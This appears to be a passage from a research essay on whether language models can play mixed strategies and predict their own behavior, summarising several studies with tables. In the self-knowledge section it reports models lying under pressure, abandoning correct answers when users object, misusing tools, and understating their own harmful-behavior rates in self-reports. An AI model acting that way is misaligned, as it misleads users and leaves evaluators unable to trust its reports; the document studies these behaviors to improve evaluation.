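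The models mostly played pure strategies. When they reasoned before answering, they almost always chose the letter that was supposed to be more likely, so if told to choose J two thirds of the time, they chose it nearly every time. Their average error over the nine targets was between 15.5 and 18.7 percentage points. A player that always chose the more likely letter, and split evenly only when told to play 50/50, would have an average error of 15.4 points. Reasoning raised the error of one open model, Qwen3.8, from 9.1 points to 18.4. Higher temperatures did not bring any open model to the required odds.

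The models failed differently when they could see their own past choices. Told to mix 50/50 over ten decisions, five of the six models switched letters 80% to 99% of the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while a fair coin would produce that split in about 12. An evaluator who only counted letters would think this was excellent mixing, even though an opponent who noticed the pattern could predict most of the moves.

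Foster then offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. They used it in almost every decision, and their errors fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 points, roughly the error that perfect mixing would produce in samples of that size.

He also had the models play a lopsided version of matching pennies against "another participant" for hypothetical prizes. The row player's prize for matching on Top was 2, 4 or 8 times the base prize. In equilibrium the row player chooses Top half the time regardless of that prize, because its mixture has to keep the opponent indifferent and the opponent's prizes don't change. Without the tool, the models chose Top between 95% and 99.7% of the time when the prize was largest. In an earlier experiment by Goeree and Holt, 96% of human subjects also chose Top.

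Access to the tool helped much less here, because the models had to decide whether to use it. The table shows average errors in percentage points.

| Model | Error with stated odds, no tool | Error with stated odds, tool | Use of the tool in games with larger prizes | Distance from equilibrium in the game, tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | Nearly always | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 85% | 4.8 |
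| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 94% | 5.4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 62% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 38%, at the largest prize | 12.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 7% | 19.1 |

To see whether an opponent could exploit the models, Foster used half of each model's replies to find the opponent's best response and the other half to test it. Four models remained exploitable even with the tool, and against them the opponent earned 4% to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff. Foster found no reliable gain against Haiku or Luna.

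The models' written reasoning suggests that they sometimes went wrong despite knowing the equilibrium. In the sample that Foster read, Gemma 4 worked out the equilibrium mixture in every reply and then argued for a single action. In one reply, it wrote, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

When the prizes were symmetric and the models had no tool, Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. Top was listed first in half of its replies as row player, so it chose Top half the time in that role, which looked like equilibrium play. If an evaluator had asked for its odds in any one conversation, an accurate report would have put the first-listed action near 100%. A report of 50% would have been false, even though it agreed with the overall count.

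These results complicate any comparison between a model's stated odds and its actions. A model might report 70% heads because it intends to play those odds, then play heads every time because it can't carry out the mixture. The evaluator can separate choosing the odds from carrying them out by using the random-number tool in the same way as the public die, with the odds and the procedure fixed before she releases the number.

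### Can models predict their own choices?

Researchers have tested whether a model's statements about itself draw on information an outsider lacks, and their results differ. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song, Mahowald and Hu studied 21 open models whose probabilities they could read. For grammar, they compared the probabilities a model gave two nearly identical sentences with its answers to questions such as which sentence was better English. For word prediction, they compared the probabilities a model gave two possible next words with its stated preference between them.

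A model will predict itself better than it predicts a very different model, even if it has no special access to its own workings. Song and colleagues therefore tested whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than those of very similar models, including ones that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. On grammar, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and once the researchers controlled for similarity between models, being the same model gave no advantage. The results for word prediction were similar, even with random strings of words that had no correct continuation.

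This is a demanding control, but the questions were about language, not the model's own probabilities. A model could judge a sentence's grammar without trying to report how likely it would be to write that sentence. The researchers also accept that larger commercial models might do better.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) came closer to asking about mixed strategies in *Me, Myself, and π*. They gave each model ethical dilemmas with two possible actions, had it reason and choose ten times, and averaged the results to estimate how likely it was to choose each action. In separate runs, they asked it to predict its eventual choice without reasoning first. They also had it answer the dilemma immediately, to check whether its prediction was just its immediate answer.

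They compared these distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how much lower a false report scores on average than an honest one under the logarithmic rule. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer than its immediate answers to the choices it made after reasoning. Across this task and three others, including one in which a model predicted a particular word of its next reply, models predicted their own behavior better than other models did (p = 0.021).

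Neither result settles whether the models have access to their own odds of choosing each option. The comparison with other models did not control for similarity between models the way Song and colleagues did. In the comparison with immediate answers, asking for a prediction may have brought a model's answer closer to its reasoned choice simply because the model processed the dilemma more broadly, and so did some of the same processing that reasoning involves. The researchers' own analysis makes this plausible, since in Qwen3-32B the request for a prediction spread the model's attention more widely over the dilemma, and this accounted for about 24% of the change in its answer.

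In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often models did things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objected, misuse a tool, or lie under pressure, using nine evaluations that covered a range of conditions. They then tested how well various predictions identified which conditions had higher rates. They used nine models from six laboratories, three of them both with and without reasoning.

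| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model describes itself, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model describes AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| The model describes itself after seeing its record under other conditions | 0.19 |
| A different model sees the same record | 0.28 |
| The model describes itself after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
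| The model describes AI agents in general after seeing those questions | 0.28 |
| Other models describe themselves after seeing those questions, averaged | 0.35 |
| Average measured behavior of other models | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself did no better than asking it about AI agents in general. The general question isn't clearly better either, since the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error. Averaging other models' answers has an advantage unrelated to self-knowledge, because it cancels out individual errors. The larger commercial models did not describe themselves detectably better than the smaller ones.

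Naming the model in the question changed the level of the answers. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, self-reports from a description were 15 percentage points lower than the same model's answers about AI agents in general. Blanket denial also explains part of the weak correlation, because an answer of 0% under every condition counts as a correlation of zero. A strictly proper rule would penalize such an answer lightly where the behavior is rare and heavily where it is common.

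The three studies disagree partly because they measured different things. A model predicting its choice in one dilemma has the prompt that the choice depends on, but no single prompt contains its rate across many conversations. A model can behave quite predictably in each conversation and still have an overall rate of 40%. Blandfort and Pawar found that one ability can improve without the other. They trained Llama-3.3-70B to predict properties of its own reply to a given prompt, and its accuracy on new kinds of prompt rose from 45.8% to 73.6%. Its ability to describe its rates barely changed, with the average correlation going from 0.18 to 0.19.

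The studies also set different standards for self-knowledge. It is easier for a model to predict its own behavior better than an average outsider than to do so better than a nearly identical model or a good general theory of AI behavior. Blandfort and Pawar found that a model's predictions after seeing the test questions contained a little information that other models' behavior didn't, with a partial correlation of 0.12. That could reflect self-knowledge or a better reading of the questions. An evaluator who can't measure a model's behavior should therefore give its self-description about as much weight as its opinion of similar models.

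### Training a model to predict itself

If models describe themselves poorly, a developer might train them to do it better. According to the theory in the earlier sections, this could change the behavior as well as the description, because a network can reduce its error by making itself easier to predict. In 2024, Premakumar and co-authors reported that small neural networks trained to predict their own internal activity as a side task became simpler, which made that activity easier to predict.

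Blandfort and Pawar trained four language models on records of their own answers and looked for changes in the models' behavior. They focused on how much more often a model agreed that it would do something when agreeing meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". This gap varies a lot between models, so general knowledge of AI doesn't help much in predicting it. After training, they measured the behavior again and tested the models' predictions on 40 categories of question left out of the training.

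| Model | Correlation of predictions with behavior before training | Correlation of new predictions with new behavior | Correlation of new predictions with old behavior | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 27 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 12 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 4 points |

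All four models learned to predict their own behavior better, and their behavior also changed, Llama's most of all. Llama's new predictions fitted its new behavior better than the old behavior recorded in its training data, so its predictions had changed along with its behavior. Qwen's predictions fitted its old behavior better, so it was partly describing how it behaved before training.

This is good evidence that training a report can change the behavior it describes, but it isn't a direct test of the incentive to stop mixing. The developers trained the models to reproduce rates recorded in advance and did not reward them for acting as they had predicted. The most likely reason the behavior changed is that the same parameters produce both the descriptions and the behavior. On one evaluation of demographic bias, three of the four models also became more like the average of other models,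 which made them easier for an outsider to predict but did not necessarily make their choices less random.

Training a model's behavior can also improve its predictions about itself. Naphade and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to 500 prompts with particular words. The model became better at naming the first or second word it would write, even though they never trained it to answer questions about itself.

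A direct test would start with three identical copies of one model. The developer would score two of them on forecasts of their own next action, crediting the score to both the forecast and the action in one copy and only to the forecast in the other. The third copy would receive no score. If the convexity argument describes how such models learn, the first copy should mix its actions least. Until someone runs this test, an evaluator who trains a model to report its odds should measure its behavior again after training and compare the reports with both the old and new measurements.
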